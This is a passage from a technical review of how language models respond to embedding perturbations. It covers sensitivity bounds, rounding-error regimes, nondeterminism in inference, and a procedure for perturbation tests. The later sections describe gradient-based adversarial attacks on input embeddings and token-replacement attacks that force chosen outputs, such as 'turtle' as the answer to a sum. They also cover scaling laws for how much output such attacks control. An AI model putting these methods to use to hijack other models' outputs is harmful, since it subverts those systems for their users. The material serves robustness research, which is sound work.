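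Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show the same effect. They compared the bound with the logit margin and with the effective vocabulary size, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which is 1 when one token has all the probability and 100 when 100 tokens share it equally.

| Prompts | Correlation of the bound with effective vocabulary size | Correlation of the bound with logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| 309 varied prompts | 0.95 | −0.40 |
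| 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions | 0.08 | 0.62 |

On the varied prompts, a larger margin went with a smaller bound. The bound increased with the margin only when the model was already confident. A more direct measure for studying flips is the distance from $h$ to a tie with token $b$. Because the logits are a linear function of $h$, this distance is exactly $(z_a - z_b)/\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert$. It is 2.2 in the 90-to-10 example and 0 in the hundred-way tie.

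The bound can rank predictions, but its absolute values are not safe distances. Liu and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 1.0 in all their experiments, although their appendix gives 0.01 as a typical value. Two lists of probabilities can never be more than $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart, so a tolerance of 1.0 permits almost any change and is far outside the range where a linear estimate is accurate.

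A high bound doesn't mean the answer is right. In one school arithmetic problem, a man earns $0.25 for each branch he trims, and the model must find the average number of branches per tree. Adding the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week cut accuracy from 100% to 0% and raised the bound from 8.2 to 47. When the prompt also left out the worked examples and told the model to solve the problem algebraically, the answer was still wrong and the bound reached 49,450. In another test, Liu and colleagues asked the model to repeat "banana" five times and found that a high, steady bound can accompany a repetitive loop, so degenerate text may be very stable.

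They also rewrote prompts to raise both accuracy and the bound, then tested the new prompts with paraphrases, synonyms and reordered examples. On ambiguous questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, these changes lowered performance by 10%, compared with 30% before the rewriting. They present these figures as illustrative. The average margin on those questions also rose from 1.5 to 4.0, and this increase, rather than the bound, could explain the improvement.

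### Random noise as a test of reasoning steps

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* does measure the response to changes at the input. The purpose of the noise experiments is to find the places in a chain of reasoning where the model is unsure. The researchers add independent Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the whole question and answer, calculate the log-probability of each token in the answer, and repeat this 20 times. The score of token $x_t$ is the variance of the results:

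$$\text{Pert}(x_t) = \operatorname{Var}_\varepsilon\left[\ln \Pr(x_t \mid \text{noisy embeddings before } t)\right]$$

The noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.001$ per coordinate, so the noise vector at each token has a length of about 0.064 when embeddings have 4,096 entries. To first order, the variance of the token's log-probability equals $\sigma^2$ times the squared norm of its gradient. Twenty random draws can therefore estimate the size of the gradient, even though none of them points along it.

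The same approximation gives the chance that one draw of noise lowers the log-probability by at least $c$:

$$\Pr(\text{drop} \ge c) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{c}{\sqrt{\text{Pert}(x_t)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a score of 0.01, a drop of 0.2, which makes the token about 18% less probable, has a chance of 2.3%. At a score of 0.04 the chance is 16%.

An example shows how this differs from ordinary confidence. Llama had to track football players who swap positions, and wrongly wrote that Claire was now "left" midfielder. It gave "left" a probability of 77.3%. Under one perturbation this fell to 69.6%, while the correct "right" rose from 22.2% to 29.5%. Later in the answer, the word "At" had a probability of only 25.2%, but noise lowered it only slightly, to 24.8%. The model could equally well have begun that sentence with "After" or "Now", so the low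 probability reflected a choice of wording rather than doubt about the answer. "Left" stayed the top token, so a test that only checks whether the top token changes would have missed the difference.

The researchers ran a larger test on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each model, they collected 300 answers with mistakes from a mathematics benchmark and 300 from a logic benchmark. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each answer, and human reviewers agreed with it on 93.9% of the 180 answers they checked. The table gives the share of answers in which the first wrong step was among the 10% of steps with the highest scores. The low-probability method ranks each step by its least probable token.

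| Model | Mathematics: noise variance | Mathematics: low probability | Logic: noise variance | Logic: low probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 19% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33% | 21% | 38% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 31% | 16% | 28% | 15% |

Noise variance was clearly better than low probability at finding the first mistake in an answer, but it missed most of them. Its lead over the best alternative was smaller. On Qwen's mathematics answers, a method designed to detect false claims reached 31%, and the gap between it and noise variance was well within the margin of error of about 6 percentage points. A variant that follows the gradient instead of using random noise did better in most of these tests.

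The advantage shrank further on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In 100 faulty answers from the newer Qwen3.5, noise variance found the first mistake in 29% and the false-claim detector in 30%. Both perturbation methods were poor at spotting false statements in short biographies of celebrities, scoring between 0.58 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A method that compares several sampled answers scored 0.78 to 0.89. The researchers suggest that invented facts often depend only weakly on the preceding text. If so, perturbing that text would have little effect on them.

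The scores rank steps within one answer. They don't give a probability of error, and scores from different answers may not be comparable.

### Embedding norms in chain-of-thought answers

A chain-of-thought answer sets out intermediate steps before its conclusion, which gives a perturbation of the prompt many chances to grow or fade. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat every step as the same function $f$ of the previous state $h$ and the prompt $x$. They assume that its slopes have fixed limits $\gamma$ and $C$:

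$$\lVert f(h_1, x_1) - f(h_2, x_2) \rVert \le \gamma \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert + C \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1, the effect of earlier steps fades, but the perturbed prompt feeds into every new step. After very many steps, the state can still differ by up to $C/(1-\gamma)$ times the size of the perturbation, so more reasoning doesn't guarantee that the difference disappears.

Wang and colleagues' assumptions don't support their further conclusion that the bound tightens as the number of steps grows. With $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the largest possible difference is 1 times the perturbation after one step, 1.5 after two, 1.75 after three, and close to 2 after many. The bound therefore can't explain why the answers in their experiments generally varied less with more steps.

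To connect the bound with embedding norms, they study linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention without softmax. If $R_x$ and $R_h$ are the largest norms of the input embedding and hidden state, and $R$ is the largest acceptable change in the output, the tolerable perturbation after very many steps is

$$\lVert \delta \rVert \le \frac{(1-\gamma)R}{\eta + \tau R_h^2}, \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\eta^2 + 4\tau^2 R_x^2 R_h^2}$$

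Here $\eta$ is the weight of the residual connection and $\tau$ depends on the training data. With $\eta = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.1$ and both norms equal to 1, the limit is $0.77R$. Doubling $R_x$ lowers it to $0.60R$. Larger norms thus reduce the perturbation the model can tolerate. The theorem and the experiments agree on this, although one sentence in the paper's introduction states the opposite.

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three reasoning benchmarks. For each pair of model and benchmark, they collected between 11 and 29 versions of the prompt and measured how much the answers to each question varied. Their measure, output fluctuation, is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum possible value. With 16 prompts, it is 0 if all give the same answer, 0.25 if eight give one answer and eight give another, and 1 if every answer is different. Fluctuation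 correlated with the norm of the input embedding (0.506) and more weakly with the norm of the final hidden state (0.229).

These perturbations were different prompts, not noise vectors, and the correlations pool all models and benchmarks. The models differed in stability, with an average fluctuation on the mathematics benchmark of 0.475 for Llama 2 and 0.097 for Qwen3. If the less stable models also have embeddings with larger norms, pooling them could produce a positive correlation even if the norm had no effect within any one model. Pooling could also produce the sudden rise in fluctuation between norms of 60 and 70, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a threshold.

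Normalisation, which the linear model lacks, is another reason for doubt. In a real model, a perpendicular perturbation of fixed length turns a long vector less than a short one, which should make inputs with larger norms less sensitive. Adding noise of the same length to embeddings of different norms, within a single model, would show which effect is stronger.

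## Separating the model's response from rounding error

Computers store numbers with limited digits, so they round the result of almost every calculation. When an experimenter compares a perturbed run with the original, the measured difference includes both the model's response and the difference in rounding error between the two runs. Rounding error hardly matters when the perturbation is large, but it can account for the whole measured difference when the perturbation is small enough.

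### How a computer rounds a small addition

A floating-point format stores a number as a fraction multiplied by a power of two. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three common formats. Float32 has 23 bits for the fraction, float16 has 10, and bfloat16, which many models use, has 7. The numbers a format can store are evenly spaced between one power of two and the next, and the spacing doubles at each power.

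The number 0.01 lies between $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-6}$. In that range, adjacent float32 values are $2^{-7} \times 2^{-23} = 2^{-30}$ apart, or about $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$. Adjacent bfloat16 values are $2^{-14}$ apart, or about $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

| Format | Fraction bits | Spacing near 0.01 | Spacing between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | 52 | $1.7 \times 10^{-18}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-15}$ |
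| float32 | 23 | $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.0000019 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0000076 | 0.016 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.000061 | 0.125 |

An addition smaller than half a step is rounded away, and one between half a step and a whole step is rounded up to a whole step. In float32, the step at 0.01 is about $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$, so adding $10^{-10}$ changes nothing, while adding $6 \times 10^{-10}$ has the same effect as adding a whole step.

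Rounding to these steps affects the earlier example of moving " apples" a small fraction of the way to " bananas". Suppose one entry of the embedding is 0.01 for " apples" and 0.02 for " bananas". Moving a hundredth of the way adds 0.0001, which bfloat16 rounds to two steps, or 0.00012. Moving a thousandth of the way adds 0.00001, which is too small to change the stored number. Rounding has less effect on the noise of 0.001 per coordinate in the earlier test of reasoning steps, which is about 16 bfloat16 steps for an entry of this size.

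Rounding can also change a perturbation's direction. A vector of length $10^{-10}$ spread evenly over 4,096 entries adds about $1.6 \times 10^{-12}$ to each, far too little to change an entry of 0.01 in float32. Float32 values are spaced more closely near zero, so a few entries very close to zero do change. If the entries followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, about ten of the 4,096 would change. The model would then receive a perturbation along only those ten coordinates, which would lose most of the direction the experimenter chose.

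The model rounds again in every layer, and the result depends on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also gives 1 after rounding.

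### Three regimes in Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when perturbations approach these limits. It tested Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in float32, using questions from TruthfulQA, a test of general knowledge, and harmful requests from AdvBench. Llama received 100 prompts from each set and ran on GPUs. GPT-OSS received 10 from each and ran on a CPU because it didn't fit in the GPUs' memory at this precision.

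They estimated directional sensitivity from two runs, but measured the final hidden state $f(x)$ instead of the logits. Each perturbation had length $\epsilon$ and direction $v$, usually a singular vector of the Jacobian. In exact arithmetic and for very small $\epsilon$, the estimate equals that vector's singular value. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the singular values ranged from 615.3 down to about $3 \times 10^{-9}$.

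They describe three regimes:

- In the constant regime, the perturbation is so small that rounding removes it, and the output is identical to the last bit.
- In the chaotic regime, the perturbation changes some stored numbers, but rounding error dominates the difference in the output. At $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$, singular vectors with very different singular values, single coordinates and a random direction all produced similar growth through the layers.
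- In the signal-dominated regime, the model's own response is larger than the rounding error. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, directions with larger singular values produced larger responses, as the Jacobian predicts.

The flat stretches in the constant regime come from the way computers store numbers. Plateaus between real activations are far wider and need a different explanation.

To measure how uneven the response is, Islam and colleagues increased $\epsilon$ in tiny steps and calculated a slope for each one:

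$$I_i = \frac{\lVert m_i - m_{i-1} \rVert}{\epsilon_i - \epsilon_{i-1}}$$

where $m_i$ is the final hidden state at step $i$. They also recorded the drift, the farthest that the hidden state moved from its value at the start of the sweep.

| Model and prompts | Mean slope | Median slope | Largest drift | Mean logit margin | Lowest logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, AdvBench | $6.76 \times 10^5$ | 0 | 0.00029 | 0.6196 | 0.6196 |
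| GPT-OSS, TruthfulQA | $2.63 \times 10^5$ | 0 | 0.00034 | 0.9767 | 0.9767 |
| Llama, AdvBench | $3.78 \times 10^6$ | 0 | 0.00010 | 0.6175 | 0.6175 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | $8.84 \times 10^6$ | 0 | 0.0146 | 0.5351 | 0.5035 |

Most steps left the hidden state unchanged, and a few made it jump. The paper attributes the jumps to an "avalanche effect" in the early layers, where a rounding difference either dies out or grows.

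The regimes appeared again when the slope measurements were repeated in bfloat16 and float64, but the transitions came at larger perturbations in bfloat16 and at much smaller ones in float64. This is good evidence that the effect comes from the number format.

### Very large slopes from very small changes

Dividing a small change in the hidden state by a far smaller step can give a mean slope in the millions. Suppose the hidden state jumps by 0.0001 in one step out of a hundred and stays the same in the others, and each step is $10^{-12}$ long. The slope at the jump is $10^8$, the mean is $10^6$ and the median is 0. The median will be zero in any model if the steps are small enough, because most of them then leave every stored number unchanged.

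The same division can explain why direction stops mattering. Suppose the true slopes stay constant, and rounding shifts the hidden state by 0.0001 in a random direction whenever a perturbation changes any stored number. The table shows the slope an experimenter would then typically measure along two of the singular vectors.

| Length of the perturbation | Measured slope, true value 615 | Measured slope, true value 31 |
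|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 615 | 31 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 615 | 33 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 1,170 | 1,000 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

This simple model reproduces the chaotic and signal-dominated regimes. Its slopes are about $10^6$ at $10^{-10}$, in line with the values above $10^6$ that Islam and colleagues report.

Ordinary rounding can produce a shift of roughly this size. *Induced Numerical Instability* gives a bound for a single operation $f$ whose slope is at most $L$:

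$$\lVert \hat{y} - f(x) \rVert \le L u \lVert x \rVert + u \lVert f(x) \rVert + O(u^2)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the computed result and $u$ is the largest relative rounding error, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in float32. *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) separates the rounding of the input, which the operation may amplify, from the rounding of the result. If the whole model were one such operation with a slope of 615 and an embedding of length 0.64, the first term would be about 0.00002. The real model also rounds inside every layer, so drifts of 0.0001 are not surprising.

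A full bound on the rounding error has to account for how errors propagate through all the layers. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) derive such a bound in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, and it depends on the size of the weights and on how fast the residual stream grows. They note that worst-case bounds of this kind are conservative. An experimenter who needs the actual error for a particular prompt has to measure it.

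Drifts of 0.0001 rarely matter for the next token. If the output-matrix rows of the two leading tokens are 1 unit apart, such a drift can change the margin between them by at most 0.0001. The average margins in the experiment were between 0.5 and 1, and in three of the four rows of results, the lowest margin equals the mean to four decimal places. In the fourth, Llama on TruthfulQA, the drift is about a hundred times larger and the lowest margin is visibly below the mean. The aggregate figures don't show whether this came from a few prompts or many.

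Islam and colleagues also suggest that GPT-OSS is more stable than Llama, possibly because of its normalisation. But they ran the two models on different hardware and with different numbers of prompts, and the models' margins on AdvBench were almost equal, so the experiment can't support that explanation.

### The largest stable step

For the France prompt, Islam and colleagues also searched for the longest perturbation that leaves every bit of Llama's hidden state unchanged. Across all 4,096 singular vectors, this length averaged $9.0 \times 10^{-11}$, with a standard deviation of $4.1 \times 10^{-11}$. It was about the same for a direction with a singular value of 615 as for one with a singular value near zero.

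They conclude that rounding sets this limit, and the earlier calculation supports this. A perturbation of length $10^{-10}$ changes only about ten entries of the invented embedding, and one of length $10^{-11}$ changes only about one. The search therefore probably found the point where the stored input or an early calculation first changes. That point reveals little about how sensitive the model is, so calling it evidence of instability throughout the embedding space overstates the result.

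A second search covered 1,000 directions in the plane of the two leading singular vectors. The reported values range from $1.80 \times 10^{-11}$ to $7.03 \times 10^{-11}$, a factor of 3.9, and the plot's caption also gives a factor of four. However, the text describes the variation as "spanning four orders of magnitude", which would be a factor of 10,000.

The stable region in this plane was an irregular polygon. The paper contrasts this with the ellipse that singular values would predict, but rounding should produce a polygon. Rounding leaves each entry of the embedding unchanged as long as the perturbation lies within a certain strip of the plane, and the overlap of many strips is a polygon.

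### Decision maps near a tie

Rounding can change the next token if the two highest logits are almost equal. To study this case, Islam and colleagues perturbed the embedding for "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens nearly tied. They then recorded which of the two had the higher logit across a grid in each of three planes around this point. Each grid extended $10^{-8}$ in every direction from the near tie in steps of $10^{-10}$, giving about 200 by 200 cells.

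| Plane | Neighbouring cells with different winners | Separate regions |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd singular vectors | 16.1% | 861 |
| 1st and 10th | 16.3% | 866 |
| 1st and 4,096th | 15.4% | 779 |

These maps are very fragmented compared with a map divided by a single straight boundary, which would separate fewer than 1% of neighbouring cells. They are still more ordered than a map made by tossing a coin for each cell, where 50% of neighbouring pairs would have different winners. The regions here contain about 50 cells on average.

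The map mostly shows rounding error because it covers an area too small for the model's own response to be visible. A perturbation of $10^{-8}$ along the most sensitive direction should move the hidden state by only about 0.000006, while the typical rounding drift was 0.0001. In float64, where rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller, the same area should have a smooth boundary or a single winner.

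Constructed ties exaggerate the risk for a single prediction, but a long answer gives the model many chances to reach a tie naturally. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 100 school mathematics problems in both bfloat16 and float16. With greedy decoding and up to 256 tokens per answer, 59 of the 100 answers differed between the two formats. In 30 of those 59, the top two logits were exactly equal in bfloat16 at the first token that differed. In the matched answers that agreed, the median margin between the top two logits was about 5.9.

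Exact ties are common in bfloat16 because its spacing is coarse. Two logits between 16 and 32 are either equal or at least 0.125 apart. Yuan and colleagues show a near tie from a real answer. In one bfloat16 run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. A single change in the top token can redirect the rest of a long answer.

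Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains many failures in multi-agent systems, in which several language models work together. They cite failure rates of 23% to 31% from earlier work but ran no multi-agent experiment. The 31% figure, which they attribute to the MetaGPT system, is for planning outputs that could not be reproduced. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) describe agents that exchange documents and diagrams, so a rounding difference in one agent can reach another only if it changes what the first agent writes. Wrong plans, ambiguous instructions and random sampling could also cause such failures, so an experiment would have to control for them.

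### A procedure for perturbation tests

Before running the model, the experimenter should subtract the original embedding from the perturbed one, using the stored values of both. The result is the perturbation the model will actually receive. If its length or direction differs much from the intended one, the intended perturbation is too small for the number format to represent accurately.

The next step is to repeat the unperturbed run under the same conditions. On a shared server, the same prompt can give different results because the server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports a test in which a Qwen3 model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave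 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Repeated runs are also a useful check in applied studies. *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of clinical AI agents, measured how much decisions varied when the input stayed the same. At temperature 0, the variation fell to zero for three of four models on local machines, but a hosted version of GPT-OSS-20B still had a score of 0.023. A perturbation effect of that size on the hosted model could be due to the server alone.

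Rounding error can affect a comparison even when repeated runs give identical output, because the computer makes the same rounding errors on every repeat but different ones on a perturbed input. Du and colleagues got exactly the same output every time within one format, yet the two formats disagreed on most prompts. The original and perturbed runs also need the same batch size. If the original runs alone and the perturbed versions run in groups of 32, the change in batch size adds another difference.

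Higher precision reduces rounding error. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics benchmark with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. In bfloat16, its answers to more than 90% of the problems differed between configurations, compared with 2.2% in float32. As Islam and colleagues note, higher precision only moves the regimes to smaller perturbations, but that is enough for most experiments.

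Float32 takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory with LayerCast, which stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers differed.

Extending a partial conversion to float32 can reduce agreement between formats. When Du and colleagues recalculated the output layer in float32 at near ties, agreement between the two formats rose from 41% to 63%, but extending float32 to earlier layers lowered it to 44%. Agreement was 100% when both sides used float32 throughout.

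An experimenter can check a measured response by repeating the test at higher precision and with several perturbation lengths. If the response comes from the model, the slope should stay about the same. If the slope changes with precision, or grows tenfold when the perturbation is ten times shorter, rounding is the likely cause.

Every run should also record the logit margin. Du and colleagues state the exact condition for rounding to replace the top token $a$ with another token $b$:

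$$\Delta z_b - \Delta z_a > z_a - z_b$$

The left side is how much more the logit of $b$ rises than that of $a$, and the right side is the original margin. In TinyLlama, switching between bfloat16 and float16 moved a typical logit by 0.026, so the gap between two logits typically changed by about 0.037. A flip at a margin of 0.01 in a 16-bit format is therefore weak evidence of sensitivity to the perturbation, whereas rounding is unlikely to explain a flip at a margin of 2.

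*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares programs for running language models and finds that their token probabilities differ even when they choose the same tokens, so the text alone doesn't show these differences.

If rounding error is still too large, the experimenter can average it out. Islam and colleagues added small random vectors $v_j$, about $10^{-9}$ long, to both the original and the perturbed embedding:

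$$D_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x + \epsilon v + v_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f(x + v_j) \right\rVert$$

For a direction with a true singular value of 615, a single measurement gave more than 900. Averaging over 10 random vectors lowered the estimate to about 600, roughly 2% below the true value, and it stayed there with 100 or more vectors.

They attribute the improvement to rounding errors being non-deterministic. This needs qualifying, because Thinking Machines shows that the same input in the same batch normally gives the same result, so running one input 100 times would repeat the same error. The added vectors help because they change which way the numbers round, so they must be large enough to alter some stored entries.

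Averaging works best for steep directions. If the errors are independent, averaging over $n$ random vectors divides the error by $\sqrt{n}$. A single measurement of 900 for a true slope of 615 implies a rounding contribution of about 660, because the squares of the slope and the rounding contribution add up to the square of the measurement. To measure a much flatter direction, reducing that contribution to 1 would take more than 400,000 random vectors and twice as many runs. Making the perturbation ten times longer reduces the error as much as averaging over a hundred times as many vectors, provided the model's response is still close to linear at that length.

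## Finding the directions to which the output is most sensitive

An optimiser can search for the sensitive directions that tests with random noise miss. The experimenter picks a target output, such as "turtle" in answer to a sum, and the optimiser adjusts a perturbation in many small steps to make the model produce it.

### How the search works

The search needs a number that shows how far the model is from the target output. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt $S$, a perturbation $P$ of its embeddings and target tokens $T_1, \dots, T_t$, the loss is

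$$L(P) = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln \Pr(T_i \mid S + P,\; T_1, \dots, T_{i-1})$$

It is zero if the model gives every target token a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. Software works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to $P$. The optimiser then moves $P$ a short way against the gradient,

$$P \leftarrow P - \eta\, \nabla L(P)$$

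where $\eta$ sets the step size, and calculates a new gradient from there. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

Suppose the model gives "turtle" a probability of 0.1%, the gradient has norm 2, and each step has length 0.1. A step against the gradient lowers the loss by about 0.2, which multiplies the probability by about 1.22. If the slope stayed the same, 31 steps would bring "turtle" to about 50%. In 4,096 dimensions, a random step of the same length typically changes the loss by only 0.2/64, or about 0.003, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. After 31 random steps, the probability would still be about 0.1%.

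The estimate of the distance to a flip uses the slope at one point, whereas an optimiser keeps correcting its direction as the slopes change. But the optimiser may not find the shortest perturbation that flips the output, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, optimised a vector for each text until the model could reproduce the text from that vector alone. When they placed such a vector in front of the prompt and the model had to write out its answers, accuracy on MMLU fell to near zero, and none of the answers were in a usable format. A random control vector barely changed accuracy.

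The damage was milder on HellaSwag, a test in which the model only has to rank four given endings. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, but returned to normal when Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in the first several layers. Blocking attention to it in the late layers, where it received the most, made little difference.

### A scaling law for perturbed positions

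Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured how much text a perturbation can control in eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The paper calls the perturbed vectors activations, but its detailed experiments change the input embeddings directly after the look-up.

For each run, he drew random tokens for both the prompt and the target. An optimiser called Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate, then had 300 steps to adjust the embeddings at the first $a$ positions. In the standard runs, the prompt contained only those $a$ tokens. He measured the share of target tokens that the model ranked first, and defined $t_{\max}$ as the target length at which this share fell to 50%. It grew in proportion to the number of perturbed positions:

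$$t_{\max} = \kappa a$$

The attack multiplier $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens per perturbed position. To test the law at the equivalent of less than one perturbed position, Fort either required a single perturbation to make $n$ different prompts produce $n$ different targets, or let the optimiser change only a random fraction $f$ of the coordinates. The law then becomes $t_{\max} = \kappa f a / n$. The table gives results for Pythia-1.4B when the optimiser can change all coordinates.

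| Perturbed positions $a$ | Simultaneous targets $n$ | $t_{\max}$ | Implied $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16.8 | 134 |
| 1 | 4 | 33.9 | 136 |
| 1 | 2 | 70.6 | 141 |
| 1 | 1 | 124.2 | 124 |
| 2 | 1 | 261.7 | 131 |
| 4 | 1 | 510.5 | 128 |
| 8 | 1 | 910.2 | 114 |

The ratio $a/n$ changes by a factor of 64 in this table, while the implied $\kappa$ stays between 114 and 141, which strongly supports a roughly linear law. A fit that also varied $f$ gave $\kappa = 128.4$.

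The perturbation can also affect a target many tokens away. In Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 random tokens between the perturbed position and the target made no visible difference to $\kappa$. With 2,000 tokens in between, $\kappa$ was still about 8, a third of its usual value.

However, $\kappa$ is not the length of text that one vector can make the model reproduce exactly, because the model gets half of the target tokens wrong at $t_{\max}$. The score also comes from teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens. When a model generates freely, one early mistake can make the rest wrong.

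Tarasov and colleagues found that this problem can occur even when scores are very high. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, optimised vectors reached 99.1% accuracy under teacher forcing but only 0.4% under greedy decoding, because the remaining errors fell on the first two tokens. They avoided this by adding each new token to the target only after the model had reproduced all the previous ones. One vector could then reproduce an average of 1,438 tokens without a mistake. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) avoided the problem by having the model produce many tokens in a single pass, so that no output token depended on an earlier mistake.

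### Input bits and output bits

Fort explains the law by counting bits. An embedding of $d$ numbers, each stored with $p$ bits, contains $dp$ bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of $V$ takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so choosing $\kappa$ tokens takes $\kappa \log_2 V$. If controlling one output bit requires $\chi$ input bits, then

$$dp = \chi\,\kappa \log_2 V \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}$$

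He calls $\chi$ the attack resistance. In a model with $d = 1{,}024$, $p = 16$, $V = 50{,}000$ and $\chi = 20$, the embedding contains 16,384 bits and each output token represents about 15.6 bits. Controlling one output token therefore takes $20 \times 15.6 = 312$ input bits, so the embedding can control 16,384/312, or about 52 tokens. Pythia-410M has embeddings of this size and a measured $\kappa$ of 70, which corresponds to a resistance of 15.

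| Model | Embedding size $d$ | Multiplier $\kappa$ | Resistance $\chi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

The paper's abstract describes the resistance as remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25. That fairly describes the Pythia models, but the full table ranges from 15 to 49. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same parameter count and embedding size, yet their multipliers differ by a factor of 1.8. Pythia-2.8B has larger embeddings than Pythia-1.4B but a smaller multiplier.

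The bit count also predicts how much weaker an attack should be when it replaces whole tokens. Fort tested this on Pythia-70M with prompts of 40 random tokens. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the best one and moved on to the next position. It had to replace about 11.7 tokens to force one chosen output token, 16.7 to force two and 33.4 to force four.

From these results he derives a multiplier of 0.12, or about 8 input tokens per output token. This average gives the most weight to the least precise of the three estimates. The usual weighting, which favours precise estimates, gives about 0.10, or 10 input tokens.

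By his figures, perturbing one embedding controls about 200 times as much output as replacing one token, whereas the bit count predicts about 525 times as much. He considers this a close match for such a simple theory, and the order of magnitude is at least right. Tokens give more control per bit, with a resistance of 8.3 against 21.7 for embeddings. He attributes this to training, in which the model receives tokens and never arbitrary vectors. A search that went back and revised earlier choices might need even fewer tokens.

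### How large the perturbations are

These perturbations change only a few positions, but their norm may be large. Nothing in Fort's loss or algorithm limits the norm of $P$, and the paper doesn't give the norm of the embeddings for comparison.

The paper prints one perturbation in full. The prompt is "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =", and changing 25 of the 1,024 coordinates in the embedding of "A" makes the model answer "turtle". The largest change to a single coordinate is 8.186, and the 25 changes together have a length of about 17.7. The original embedding would be that long only if its entries were typically about 0.55 in size. In GPT-2's embedding table, the token "$" has several neighbours within a distance of 4. Scales differ between models, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a change of length 17.7 is probably very large.

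Part of that length comes from using so few coordinates. If the gradient is spread evenly over all 1,024, a perturbation that uses all of them needs only $\sqrt{25/1024}$, or 16%, of the length (about 2.8) for the same first-order effect. But nothing pushed the optimiser to keep its perturbations short. At the learning rate of 0.1 used in the experiments, Adam's first step changes every coordinate by about 0.1, which already moves a 1,024-entry vector by 3.2.

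If the perturbation is much longer than the original embedding, the original contributes almost nothing to the first layer's input after normalisation. The scaling law would then measure how much control a freely chosen vector can have, not how sensitive the model is to small changes around "A".

### Searches that stay near the original tokens

An easier target may need a much shorter perturbation. An informal experiment used ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in blanks, with the prompt "The animal that says bark is a ____". The target was the model's output probabilities when "neigh" replaces "bark". The optimiser could change every word in the prompt, and it quickly brought the output close to the target.

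After 500 steps, the vector for " bark" had moved only 0.8, although " neigh" was about 2.5 away. It had moved more toward " neigh" than toward any other token, but the cosine was only about 0.3, so it had covered roughly a tenth of the distance. Even after 10,000 steps, it was still closer to " bark" than to any other token. The model gave the answer for a horse while every vector in the prompt was still nearest to its original word, so checking which token is closest is a poor way to predict the output.

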